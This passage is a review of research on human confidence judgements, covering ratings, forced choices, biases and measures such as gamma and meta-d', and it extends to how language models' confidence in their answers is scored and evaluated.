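Both options differed between those tests. A later experiment with 32 people kept the right answer the same, always an original pair, and changed only the wrong one. People got 73% right when the wrong answer was a rearranged pair and 84% right when it consisted of new words. Their confidence in right answers was 85% with rearranged pairs and 84% with new words. The data were about four times more likely if the wrong answer had no effect on confidence than if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect.

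Zawadzka and colleagues found that people were more confident when the evidence for the option they rejected was stronger. This makes sense if confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen option, because that evidence has to be stronger to exceed strong evidence for the other option. Suppose the evidence for the right option has a mean of 1 and the evidence for the wrong one has a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. When people choose correctly, the evidence for their choice averages 1.29. If the mean for the wrong option rises to 1, that average rises to 1.56, while accuracy falls from 76% to 50%.

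Not every memory experiment fits this pattern. Horry and Brewer showed people faces and then asked them to pick each one out from a group. When the other faces looked more like the right one, people were less accurate and less confident in their right answers. Hanczakowski and colleagues reply that the experiment did not separate a wrong face's resemblance to the face in memory from its resemblance to the right face on the screen.

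A 1981 experiment by Endel Tulving separated confidence from accuracy. People studied halves of pictures and then had to recognise them. When the wrong option resembled a different studied picture, accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than when it was an unrelated new picture, but confidence was about the same. When the wrong option was the other half of the right picture, people were less confident than when it resembled a different studied picture, even though they were slightly more accurate. So the rejected option did affect confidence, apparently through how much the two options looked alike.

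The rejected options matter much more in a visual task from *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (Li and Ma, 2020). Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot. They imagined each cloud as a group of people seen from above, with a different shirt colour for each group, and decided which group the black dot belonged to. They then rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

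Experiments with three options can separate two possible bases for confidence, the chance of being right and the gap between the two most probable options. Suppose someone gives the three groups probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% on one trial, and 50%, 25% and 25% on another. The chance of being right is 50% both times, but the gap is 5 percentage points on the first trial and 25 on the second. With only two options and a probability *p* for the better one, the gap is always 2*p* − 1, so ranking answers by the gap gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of being right.

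Li and Ma found that people's confidence ratings followed the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. In three experiments with 13, 11 and 11 people, a model based on this gap fit the ratings better than one based on the chance of being right, by 391, 541 and 100 AIC points. It also fit better than a model based on uncertainty across all three groups, by more than 1,000 points each time. The gap model's lead over the chance-of-being-right model was smallest in the last experiment, where people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Feedback might have taught them to report the chance of being right, but Li and Ma's simulations suggest that the positions of the black dots people classified were enough to shrink the lead.

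One possible explanation for this result is that people were rating how sure they were that they had picked the best option, rather than how sure they were that it was right. Someone can be certain that one group is the most likely and still think it has only a 50% chance of being right. Li and Ma also suggest that people might drop the least likely group and treat the rest as a choice between two.

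The gap between the best two options doesn't explain confidence in every task with three options. Rahnev describes an experiment in which people picked the colour with the most dots. They were more accurate but less confident when the three colours had 98, 72 and 72 dots than when they had 98, 84 and 48. If confidence depended on the gap, it would have been higher in the first display, where the gap is larger.

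No single rule about rejected options covers these results, perhaps partly because the options were easier to assess in some experiments than in others. Li and Ma's participants could look at all three groups for as long as they liked, whereas people in the recognition tests had to judge each word pair from memory.

### Earlier answers affect the next rating

A rating of one answer also depends on the answers before it. In experiments that Rahnev and his colleagues reported in 2015, people who had been confident on one trial tended to be more confident on the next, even when it was a completely different task. Making the first trial easier raised confidence on the second without making people more accurate. The researchers called this **confidence leak**. According to Rahnev, later studies found it between perceptual and memory tasks, and even when people didn't have to rate their confidence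 on the first task.

Confidence leak makes "absolute" ratings partly relative, because the same signal can get a higher rating after an easy question than after a hard one. It pulls each rating towards the previous one, so people aren't using the previous answer as a standard of comparison. If they were, an easy question should make the next one feel harder and lower their confidence in it.

Mixing tasks has a related effect. When people alternate between a task that calls for cut-offs close to zero and one that calls for cut-offs further out, their cut-offs for each task move towards those for the other. They become less confident on the first task and more confident on the second, with no change in accuracy on either. Rahnev attributes this to the difficulty of keeping two sets of cut-offs in mind, and thinks confidence leak may have a similar cause.

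People's confidence in an answer also depends on how good they believe they are at the task. In a 2024 study by Van Marcke and colleagues, people trained on a task and received false feedback that they were doing better or worse than others. The feedback changed their confidence in a later test, but not their accuracy. Giving some people harder training had the same effect as telling them they were doing badly. This is reasonable, since someone who has been doing badly at a task should expect to make more errors.

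Magnetic stimulation of the brain can also change confidence without changing accuracy. Rahnev describes one study in which bursts of three pulses to the prefrontal cortex lowered confidence, and another in which single pulses to the same place raised it.

Moving the cut-offs up or down could by itself produce any of these effects, so a person's average confidence is a poor measure of how much they know about their own errors.

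### Are absolute and relative accuracy different skills?

Psychologists who study memory and reading often score one set of ratings for both absolute accuracy (calibration) and relative accuracy (discrimination). For relative accuracy, Nelson (1984), in *A Comparison of Current Measures of the Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Predictions*, recommended a statistic called gamma:

$$G=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

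*C* is the number of pairs in which the item with the better result had the higher rating, and *D* is the number in which it had the lower one. Neither count includes ties. If no ratings are tied and each item is either right or wrong, AUC is (1 + *G*)/2.

Absolute and relative accuracy often depend on different factors. In *Individual Differences in Absolute and Relative Metacomprehension Accuracy* (Maki, Shields and colleagues, 2005), college students read texts, predicted how well they would do on a test about them, and then took the test. Absolute accuracy depended on the students' verbal ability and the difficulty of the texts, but relative accuracy, measured by gamma, did not.

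Students don't necessarily have one skill for judging their overall level and another for telling which texts they understood, because absolute accuracy and gamma are calculated from the same predictions. Suppose every student predicts 70% on average, whatever the text. Those who score 50% on a hard text are overconfident by 20 points, and those who score 80% on an easy one are underconfident by 10. Their absolute accuracy changes even though they make their predictions in the same way. Gamma needn't change, because it depends on the order of the predictions and not on their average level.

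Moving a cut-off can even change gamma. For the one-signal respondent described earlier, who can say only "sure" or "unsure", moving the cut-off from 0.5 down to −1 without changing the signal lowers AUC from 0.69 to 0.57 but raises gamma from 0.67 to 0.78. Most pairs are now ties, which gamma ignores, and the few that remain are mostly in the right order. A researcher would conclude that relative accuracy had improved if they used gamma, but that it had got worse if they used AUC.

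*Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* (Seow, Fleming and Hauser, 2025) provides a larger data set with better control of difficulty. Its 327 participants did 150 trials of a memory task, choosing which of two animals they had just seen, and 150 of a perceptual task, choosing which of two boxes held more dots. After each answer they rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The difficulty adjusted automatically to each person, which kept average accuracy at 71% for memory and 72% for perception.

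People who were confident on one task were usually confident on the other, with a correlation of 0.65 between their average ratings. Seow and colleagues also measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones after accounting for how well the person does the task. Efficiency on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.31.

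This looks like a general level of confidence alongside a task-specific ability to spot errors, but one set of habits with the scale could also produce the pattern, since both measures again come from the same ratings. A person who sets low cut-offs for high ratings in both tasks will have high average confidence in both. How well they separate right answers from wrong ones depends on the signal in each task, and a person can have a good signal for animals without having one for dots. People rated their right answers 16 points higher than their wrong ones in the memory task but only 6 points higher in the perceptual task, although accuracy was nearly the same.

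Efficiency is also harder to measure. An average rating uses all 150 trials, but efficiency depends on how people rated their errors, and each person made only about 43 errors per task. The wide interval is consistent with a modest correlation or with none.

None of these studies asked people to compare two of their own answers, so they can't show whether rating and comparing are separate abilities.

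### Anxiety, gender and underconfidence

Differences between people raise the same problem. In the study by Seow and colleagues, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression gave lower ratings, although they were just as accurate as everyone else. For each standard deviation increase in symptoms, confidence was 0.12 standard deviations lower, or roughly one percentage point. People with more symptoms of compulsivity gave slightly higher ratings.

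A lower average could mean that anxious people have stricter cut-offs, so they need more evidence before they say "90%". It could also mean that their signal differs, because they find more reasons to think they were wrong. Average ratings can't distinguish these explanations, but the time people take to give a rating might.

Katyal and Fleming (2026), in *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence*, used this idea to reanalyse four online experiments with 1,447 people in total. The participants chose between two options in perceptual or memory tasks and then rated their confidence. Both anxious people and women gave lower ratings on average. Among people who took longer to give their ratings, the gap between those with high and low anxiety was wider, but the gap between women and men was narrower, and it disappeared among the slowest.

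Katyal and Fleming explained this with a model in which people keep gathering evidence about their answer after giving it. Stricter cut-offs matter most for quick ratings, and later evidence can gradually overcome them. If the later evidence is biased against the answer, the bias builds up as long as the person keeps thinking. When they fitted the model to each participant, women had stricter cut-offs than men but no reliable bias in the later evidence. Anxious people had both stricter cut-offs and biased later evidence. They also gained less from the extra time, because their later evidence was less informative about whether they had been right.

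This is better evidence for two sources of underconfidence than a difference in average ratings would be. But the effects were not equally clear in all four experiments, and Katyal and Fleming didn't control how long people thought, so slow and fast raters may differ in other ways. A stronger test would have the same people rate some answers immediately and others after a delay. Katyal and Fleming also note that "underconfidence" here means lower confidence than another group. The same data could be described as overconfidence in men.

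If the model is right, the two sources should affect comparisons differently. Stricter cut-offs shouldn't change which of two answers a woman is surer of. The bias in anxious people grows with time, so it would cancel out only if they had thought about both answers for equally long. Otherwise they should favour the answer they had thought about for less time, which could make their choices worse as well as their ratings lower.

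## How people choose the surer of two answers

In the confidence forced choice, people make two decisions and then choose the one they are more confident about, without rating either. Klever, Mamassian and Billino (2022) used a typical version in *Age-related differences in visual confidence*. Participants saw two striped patches for just under a fifth of a second and pressed a button to say which had the higher contrast. They did the same for two new patches, then pressed another button to say which decision they were more confident about. One patch in each pair had a contrast of 22% and the other had one of seven contrasts from 13% to 31%, so some decisions were much easier than others.

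Researchers sort the decisions into those people chose and those they declined, and draw a psychometric curve for each set. The curve shows how often people give a particular answer, such as "the left patch", at each strength of the stimulus. It climbs from near 0% to near 100%, and a steeper climb means that people can detect smaller differences. The curve for the chosen decisions is steeper if people can tell their better decisions from their worse ones, whereas the two curves would coincide if people picked at random.

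In a simulation by Mamassian and de Gardelle, the slope was 1.01 for all decisions and 1.47 for the chosen ones. With those slopes, decisions about a stimulus half a unit from the boundary between the two answers are right 69% of the time overall and 77% of the time when chosen. Because the curves compare decisions about equally strong stimuli, the difference can't come only from people picking the easier display.

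Real participants show the same effect. De Gardelle and Mamassian (2015), in *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments*, had 15 adults judge the direction of moving dots. To be right 75% of the time, participants needed the dots to drift 3.1° from horizontal on the decisions they chose and 5.3° on the ones they declined.

Researchers can also look only at the trials with one right decision and one wrong one. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people had 0.8 seconds to look for a small, faint target in each display. The 22 participants in the analysis picked the right decision on 57% of these trials. This rose to 71% when they had found one target and missed the other. When they had missed a target in one display and correctly said there was none in the other, they scored 52%. A score near chance isn't surprising here, since they had seen no target in either display.

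Simon Barthelmé and Pascal Mamassian used the method in a 2009 study of how well people judge visual uncertainty. The method's main advantage is that it needs no rating scale, but people have to remember how confident they were in their first decision while they make the second.

That drawback may matter more for some people than for others. Klever and colleagues tested 30 people aged 19 to 38 and 30 aged 60 to 78. Both groups were more accurate on the decisions they chose, but the older group gained less. Across both groups, people who did better on tests of cognitive control, such as switching between rules and suppressing habitual responses, also tended to make better confidence choices. Klever and colleagues also measured how many digits participants could repeat backwards, because short-term memory might affect performance on the task. The older group averaged 4.4 digits and the younger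 group 5.0. A lower score on confidence choices could therefore come from a worse confidence signal or from difficulty keeping a good one in memory.

### A model of the choice

Mamassian and de Gardelle's model starts with a stimulus of strength *μ*, such as a patch tilted some distance to the right. The person receives a noisy reading of it, *s*, and answers "right" if *s* is above a boundary *θ* and "left" if it is below. Confidence depends on a second quantity, *w*:

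$$w=\beta\,\frac{\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)s-\theta}{\sigma}+\text{confidence noise}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the sensory noise in *s*. Dividing by it expresses confidence in the same units for every task, so a decision about tilt can be compared with one about pitch. The multiplier *β* is 1 if the person judges their own sensory noise correctly and higher if they are overconfident.

**Confidence noise** is random error added after the decision, including error in remembering the first confidence. Suppose *θ* is 0, *σ* and *β* are 1, and *α* is 0. Someone gets a reading of 1.2 on the first display and answers "right", then gets −0.8 on the second and answers "left". The first reading is farther from the boundary, so without confidence noise they always choose the first decision. If each confidence has noise with a standard deviation of 1, they choose it only 61% of the time.

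The weight *α* is the **confidence boost**, the share of the confidence evidence that comes from information the decision didn't use. For example, people may keep processing an image after they have answered, or notice that their hand hesitated. When *α* is 1, its maximum, the true strength of the stimulus replaces the original reading. Nobody has perfect access to that strength, but this case is a convenient upper limit.

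A boost lets people notice errors. Suppose a patch has a strength of 1 to the right, but an unlucky reading of −0.3 leads the person to answer "left". Without a boost, the evidence behind their confidence weakly favours "left". With a boost of 0.5, *w* becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.35, which favours "right". The model treats this conflict as negative confidence, −0.35, so the person will prefer any other decision where the confidence evidence supports the answer they gave.

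Confidence noise and boost are hard to tell apart because noise makes choices worse and boost makes them better, so their effects can cancel out. In the earlier tilt task, the evidence averages 1 for right tilts and −1 for left tilts, and people answer 84% of trials correctly. Someone with no confidence noise and no boost, who has perfect access to an imperfect reading, would pick the right decision over a wrong one 80% of the time. Someone with a full boost and confidence noise of 1.7, who has taken a perfect second look but remembers it badly, would also do so 80% of the time.

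Mamassian and de Gardelle use this equivalence to define **confidence efficiency**. For each person, they find the amount of noise that would make someone with a full boost choose equally well, and compare it with the amount for an ideal observer, who has no boost and no confidence noise:

$$\eta=\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{ideal}}}{\tau_{\text{person}}}\right)^2$$

In the tilt example, *τ*<sub>ideal</sub> is 1.7. If confidence noise of 1 brings a person with no boost down from 80% to 67%, their *τ* is 3.2, so their efficiency is (1.7/3.2)², or about 0.28. Efficiency can exceed 1 if the boost more than makes up for the noise.

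Efficiency can be estimated from one difficulty level, but separating noise from boost requires several. Without a boost, confidence depends only on the reading that produced the decision, whereas with a large boost it also depends on the actual strength of the stimulus, which changes the pattern of choices across easy and hard pairs. With seven stimulus strengths and two answers for each display, there are 7 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 196 kinds of pair, and the model predicts how often people will choose the first decision as the surer one in each. In simulations, estimates of noise and boost were imprecise with fewer than about 1,000 pairs, although estimates of efficiency were still reliable. Participants completed 420 pairs in the ageing experiment and 280 in the visual search experiment.

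Mamassian and de Gardelle applied the model to the pooled data from their 2015 experiment and estimated a confidence efficiency of about 0.5 and confidence noise of about 1. They could rule out a confidence boost of 1, but not a boost of 0. On this task, people seem to have judged their decisions mainly from the evidence they had used to make them, with some loss of information.

The model also defines confidence unusually, as a person's estimate of their self-consistency, the chance that they would give the same answer if they saw the same thing again. (Researchers measure self-consistency in language models by asking again.) Self-consistency usually matches the chance of being right, but not in an illusion. Someone who always sees one of two equal lines as longer will be wrong every time but perfectly self-consistent. Mamassian and de Gardelle would not call that person overconfident, because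 the error is in perception rather than in the judgement of it.

The difference matters to anyone who uses comparisons to find errors. A person choosing between a systematic mistake and a right answer they are unsure of may choose the mistake, and by this definition they would have compared their confidence correctly.

### Biases that don't cancel

The confidence forced-choice method disregards biases in confidence, which Mamassian (2020) lists as a benefit in *Confidence Forced-Choice and Other Metaperceptual Tasks*, but only if those biases affect both decisions equally. People also have biases towards particular kinds of decision.

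The 2015 experiment paired two displays of moving dots. In one, the dots moved in nearly the same direction, with a standard deviation of 5°, and in the other their directions were much more scattered, with a standard deviation of 25°. The researchers adjusted the average direction so that people were about equally accurate on both. There was no overall preference, but some people tended to be surer of their decisions about the scattered dots and others of their decisions about the uniform ones. Most had the same preference when they came back a week later, and the correlation between the two sessions was 0.69.

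Participants also tended to favour the first decision. On average, this bias was equivalent to choosing it 57% of the time when the two decisions were equally hard. The bias was also stable over the week, but the measure of how closely people's choices followed the difficulty of the displays was not reliably stable. That last result is weak because there were only 15 participants, but it suggests that one session may measure a person's habits in comparing better than their skill.

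In the visual search experiment, people preferred decisions in which they had reported a target. This helped them choose the correct decision when they had found a target in one display and missed one in the other. But when they had reported a target that wasn't there, they picked the correct "absent" decision only 44% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance. They also preferred decisions about smaller search areas, which is sensible because they were less likely to have overlooked something in a small area.

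*Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* (Constant, Filevich and Mamassian, 2025) reports a more surprising bias. When lines move behind a round window and their ends are hard to see, their direction is ambiguous. People tend to see them moving at right angles to their length, which is the slowest motion consistent with the image. The usual explanation is that most things we see are still or move slowly, so the visual system expects slow motion.

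In one condition of the experiment, this expectation favoured the correct answer, and in the other it favoured neither answer. People were more confident in decisions that agreed with the expectation, even after the analysis allowed for the greater accuracy of those decisions. They chose the two conditions equally often only when they were much less accurate in the condition where the expectation helped, for example 57% correct compared with 85%. In the model that best explained the results, the expectation influenced the decision, and agreement with it then served as an extra cue to confidence, so people in effect counted the expectation twice.

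The way people use a rating scale would not easily explain this bias, because they had no scale. If ratings and comparisons depend on the same signal, ratings of the same displays should also show the bias.

### Comparing a sight with a sound

If the brain kept confidence about sights and confidence about sounds in different formats, a person would have to convert one into the other to compare them, and the conversion would probably add error. Comparing confidence about two sights should then be easier than comparing confidence about a sight and a sound.

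De Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian (2016), in *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition*, tested this. In the visual task, people saw two striped patches in turn and said whether the second was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. In the auditory task, they heard two tones and said whether the second was higher or lower. Everyone did four blocks of 100 pairs of decisions, covering visual then visual, auditory then auditory, visual then auditory, and auditory then visual. The difficulty adjusted automatically to keep accuracy at about 80%.

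The table shows how much more sensitive people were on the decisions they chose than on the ones they declined, as a percentage of the average of the two.

| Decision | Compared with the same task | Compared with the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 62% | 71% |
| Auditory | 39% | 30% |

People were better at judging their visual decisions than their auditory ones, but they compared two decisions from different tasks about as well as two from the same task. When the researchers combined the data from both tasks, the results were about four times more likely if there was no difference than if people compared better within a task. Two of the same researchers had earlier found the same result with two visual tasks.

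This is moderate evidence for a common scale. The analysis included 20 of the 24 people tested, and it could have missed a small loss from conversion. For the auditory task alone, the data were only two and a half times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. One of the four people left out had chosen the auditory decision in 86% of the mixed pairs, so someone could have a common scale and still favor one task.

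The participants may also have compared something simpler than confidence, such as how quickly they made each decision. They answered faster when they were more confident, even after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of each stimulus. Speed is in the same units for sights and sounds, so people could have picked the faster decision. De Gardelle and colleagues didn't vary speed separately from confidence, so their results don't rule this out.

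### What children can compare

Children can compare their confidence in two answers by about the age of six. Baer and Odic (2020), in *Children flexibly compare their confidence within and across perceptual domains*, asked 6- and 7-year-olds to make two decisions and say which they were more confident about. The decisions could be of the same kind, such as two judgements of number, or of different kinds, such as judging which area was bigger and judging an emotion. The children compared their confidence equally well in both cases.

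*Domain-Generality is an Emergent, not Inherent, Property of Metacognition* reports on 263 children aged 4 to 7 and 236 adults, who did memory and perceptual tasks. Children aged six and older could compare their confidence in a memory with their confidence in something they had seen, but four- and five-year-olds struggled to do so.

Children's ratings of single answers look less unified. In *Perceptual and Memory Metacognition in Children*, Baer, Ghetti and Odic (2021) analysed data from 110 children aged 4 to 7. In the memory task, the children saw coloured drawings and were later asked, for example, whether the fox had been yellow or blue. In the perceptual task, they picked the larger of two blobs. After each answer, they pointed to one of three pictures of a child who looked really sure, kind of sure or not so sure. They were right about 70% of the time on both tasks and tended to be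 surer when they were right.

But the children who were better at judging their memories weren't reliably better at judging what they saw. Baer and colleagues measured this ability in four ways and found no significant correlation between the tasks on any measure. Each child answered only 32 scored questions per task and got about ten wrong, so the measures were noisy and could have hidden a modest correlation.

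These findings don't necessarily mean that children have separate abilities for rating and a shared one for comparing. The comparisons test whether a child can put two confidences on one scale, while the correlations test whether a child with a good confidence signal for one task also has a good one for the other. A family's kitchen and bathroom scales both measure in kilograms, so anyone can compare their readings, even if one is accurate and the other isn't. Similarly, a child could have a precise confidence signal for memories and an imprecise one for areas, with both on the same scale.

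The study of 263 children and 236 adults supports this reading. At every age, people who were more confident than others on the memory task also tended to be more confident on the perceptual task. How well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones was specific to each task. Yet everyone from the age of six could compare their confidence between the two tasks.

### Rating and comparing the same things

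Very few experiments have asked the same people both to rate and to compare the same items. The best known comes from *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks* (McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues, 2001). In one of the paper's experiments, people read 60 general knowledge statements, half of them true, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 that each was true. They then saw the same statements in 30 pairs, knowing that exactly one in each pair was true, and rated their confidence in each statement again.

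Suppose someone is 80% confident in statement A and 40% confident in statement B, and then learns that exactly one of them is true. If the statements are otherwise unrelated, the chance that A is true and B false is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance that B is true and A false is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The other two possibilities have dropped out. Confidence in A should therefore be

$$\frac{0.48}{0.48+0.08}\approx0.86$$

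If a person learns that A's only rival is a statement they already doubt, they should become surer of A. McKenzie and colleagues compared this reasoning with simpler rules that people might follow.

| Rule | New confidence in A | New confidence in B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability theory | 86% | 14% | Ruled out |
| Probability theory, with the rival given half its proper weight | 83% | 25% | Viable |
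| Keep the difference between the ratings | 70% | 30% | Viable |
| Keep the ratio between the ratings | 67% | 33% | Ruled out |

The researchers let the weight on the rival statement vary in all but the first rule, so the figures in the table are only examples. People gave too little weight to how plausible the rival was. In a follow-up, McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle (2004) questioned whether this is a mistake. They proposed judging people against models that don't assume they fully believe what the experimenter tells them. For instance, someone who suspects that both statements might be true has good reason to give the rival less weight.

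All four rules calculate the new confidence from the two original ratings, and none reverses the order of the statements. If people follow one of these rules, a single store of confidence is enough to explain both sets of reports. But the experiment wasn't designed to test that assumption. It also differs from asking people to compare two of their own answers, because pairing the statements gives people new information by making evidence against B count as evidence for A.

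Lisi, Pabst and Wood (2025), in *Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions*, measured confidence without ratings or explicit comparisons. Participants made a first decision, such as which of two countries had the higher GDP per person, and then a second about a new pair. The correct answer to the second was on the right of the screen if their first answer was correct, and on the left if it was wrong. Participants knew this rule, so those who were sure of their first answer had reason to favour the right on the second, and how strongly they favoured it shows how confident they were.

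We can calculate the lean exactly for someone who uses the rule perfectly. Normally, they would pick the right-hand option whenever the evidence for it was above zero. If they are 80% sure of their first answer, they should pick the right-hand option whenever the evidence for it is above −0.84 standard deviations. If they are 50% sure, the cut-off stays at zero.

Lisi and colleagues reanalysed two published studies and ran two new ones. In the first new study, 21 people did the GDP task. In the second, 23 people did the GDP task and judged which display had more dots, and some of them also judged the calories in foods. People leaned less than they should have after perceptual decisions, which indicates underconfidence. This bias was weaker after knowledge decisions, but their confidence varied more at random.

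Lisi and colleagues argue that this challenges models with a single process for judging all decisions. It is a weaker challenge to the idea that ratings and comparisons share a signal, because everyone used the same method of expressing confidence throughout. A shared signal could be low for perceptual decisions and noisy for knowledge decisions, in which case both ratings and comparisons should show these differences. People choosing between a decision about dots and an equally accurate one about GDP should then favour the one about GDP.

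Without a direct test, we can only check whether ratings and comparisons give similar results in separate experiments. Palmer and colleagues found with ratings that older people were worse at judging their perceptual decisions, and Klever and colleagues later found the same with comparisons. Experiments with ratings also suggest that people don't fully allow for extra noise in what they see. When Mamassian and de Gardelle reanalysed the moving-dots data, they found a small bias of the same kind in comparisons, with people too confident about the scattered dots. Unsteady or badly placed cut-offs can't explain that bias, because comparisons don't use cut-offs.

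Even the overall efficiencies of ratings and comparisons are similar. An influential 2012 study by Maniscalco and Lau, which used ratings, reported a ratio equivalent to about 0.59 on Mamassian and de Gardelle's scale. Mamassian and de Gardelle found 0.5 for comparisons, but they warn against reading much into the similarity because the tasks, the people and the methods of calculation all differed.

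A single signal would produce these similarities, but two separate abilities that had both adapted to the same perceptual system might produce them too. The evidence for separate abilities is weaker still. None of these experiments found that people reliably rate one answer higher and then choose the other, or that practice improves their discrimination in ratings without improving their comparisons, though the experiments weren't designed to look for either result.

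## How language models score a single answer

Psychologists have to infer a person's confidence mostly from reports and behaviour. For many language models, researchers can also read the numbers inside the program, so they have several ways to get a confidence score for a single answer.

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. A model that has answered "Yorkshire" might give its confidence as 90 out of 100. The model generates this stated score like any other text, so the score may depend on which numbers it tends to generate as well as on the information it learned in training.

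Researchers can also use the probabilities behind the text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in option B. For a longer answer, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities:

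$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

*L* is the number of tokens, and each term is the log probability of one token given those before it. Cacioli notes that this score partly measures fluency, so odd phrasing can lower the score of a correct answer. Another score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to its answer being true when it is shown that answer.

To measure self-consistency, researchers ask the same question several times. If "Yorkshire" comes back nine times out of ten, the score is 0.9.

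Finally, researchers can use questions with known answers to train a probe, a small formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained component of this sort reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for XGBoost, a separate classifier and the best-known alternative in the comparison. Accepting only answers scoring above 0.5 raised accuracy from 81% to 95% but rejected 24% of the right answers.

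These scores can disagree about the same answer. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time it is asked, yet give its confidence as 60%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares several scores on 99 trivia questions. The stated score had a higher AUC than P(True) for a DeepSeek model (0.96 compared with 0.92) but a lower one for Claude Sonnet (0.94 compared with 0.96). The DeepSeek model got only nine questions wrong, so a few more errors could have changed its result.

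*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a larger disagreement. Twenty models gave stated confidence scores on one set of questions, and on another they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Models' performance on the two tests was uncorrelated. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its stated scores had a respectable AUC of 0.77. The two tests used different questions, so the format may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

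All these scores could still be imperfect measures of a single confidence signal, but a developer who has tested one can't assume the others work equally well.

### Stated scores bunch near the top

Models mostly use a few numbers on a 0–100 confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of all its scores. GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a score of 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those were right.

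Bunching creates many ties, which can hide differences that the model could express in a comparison. To see whether a different scale would help, Dai and Wang asked for confidence from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They measured discrimination by the distance between right and wrong answers:

$$z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of right answers that got high scores, *F* is the share of wrong answers that got high scores, and *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. The 0–20 scale gave the best result for all six models and for a seventh, smaller one. The 0–5 scale gave the worst result.

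| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 |

Switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale brings modest gains. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the switch would raise AUC by about 0.005 to 0.02, for example from 0.90 to 0.91 for GPT-5.2. Calibration also improved, with GPT-5.2's expected calibration error falling from 0.08 to 0.05.

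Raising the lowest allowed score to 60 reduced discrimination for all six models, because their scores stayed near the top of the scale instead of spreading out. The models also still tended to give round numbers on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's scores were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's scores were well outside the allowed range.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. First, a score counted as "high" if it was above a fixed fraction of the scale, such as 90%. On the 0–100 scale, that includes scores of 91 or more, but on the 0–5 scale it includes only 5, so changing the scale also changed the cut-off. Second, the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are inconsistent. They imply that it gave 100 to about 60% of its wrong answers. A right answer can at best tie with these, so the AUC couldn't have been much above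 0.7, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. The bunching is less doubtful, since other researchers have found it too.

### Allowing for accuracy

AUC depends partly on how good a model is at the task. In the tilt task from earlier, the averages of the evidence for right tilts and for left tilts are 2 standard deviations apart, a distance psychologists call *d*′. Someone who bases their confidence on all of this evidence has an AUC of 0.80. If the patches are harder to see and *d*′ falls to 1, the same person's AUC falls to 0.66, because they have less evidence to judge their answers by, even though they are just as good at judging them.

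**Meta-*d*′** corrects for this. It is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the respondent's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the respondent's actual *d*′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the ratings use all the evidence behind the decisions and lower if some of it is lost.

The M-ratio and AUC can rank two models differently, as in this invented example:

| | *d*′ | Meta-*d*′ | M-ratio | AUC |
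|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on an easier task | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Model on a harder task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |

The model on the harder task makes better use of its evidence, but the other model's ratings are still more useful for deciding which answers to trust.

Servajean and Servajean (2026) found a real case like this in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences in each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the". The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task had a higher AUC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower M-ratio.

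All the M-ratios were below 1, ranging from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' ratings reflected most but not all of the evidence behind their decisions. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.21 higher than DeepSeek's and 0.09 higher than Mistral's, although the second gap was too uncertain to matter much in practice. On the positive-or-negative task, GPT-5 and Mistral had clearly higher M-ratios than DeepSeek.

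Calculating meta-*d*′ requires a task with two possible responses. An open question such as "Where was Henry I born?" doesn't meet this requirement, and Cacioli argues that researchers who calculate an M-ratio anyway derive both *d*′ and meta-*d*′ from the same confidence scores. The ratio is then near 1 whatever the model does. Dai and Wang's M-ratios have this problem, so the table of their results omits them.

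For open questions, Cacioli uses the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once you know the confidence score:

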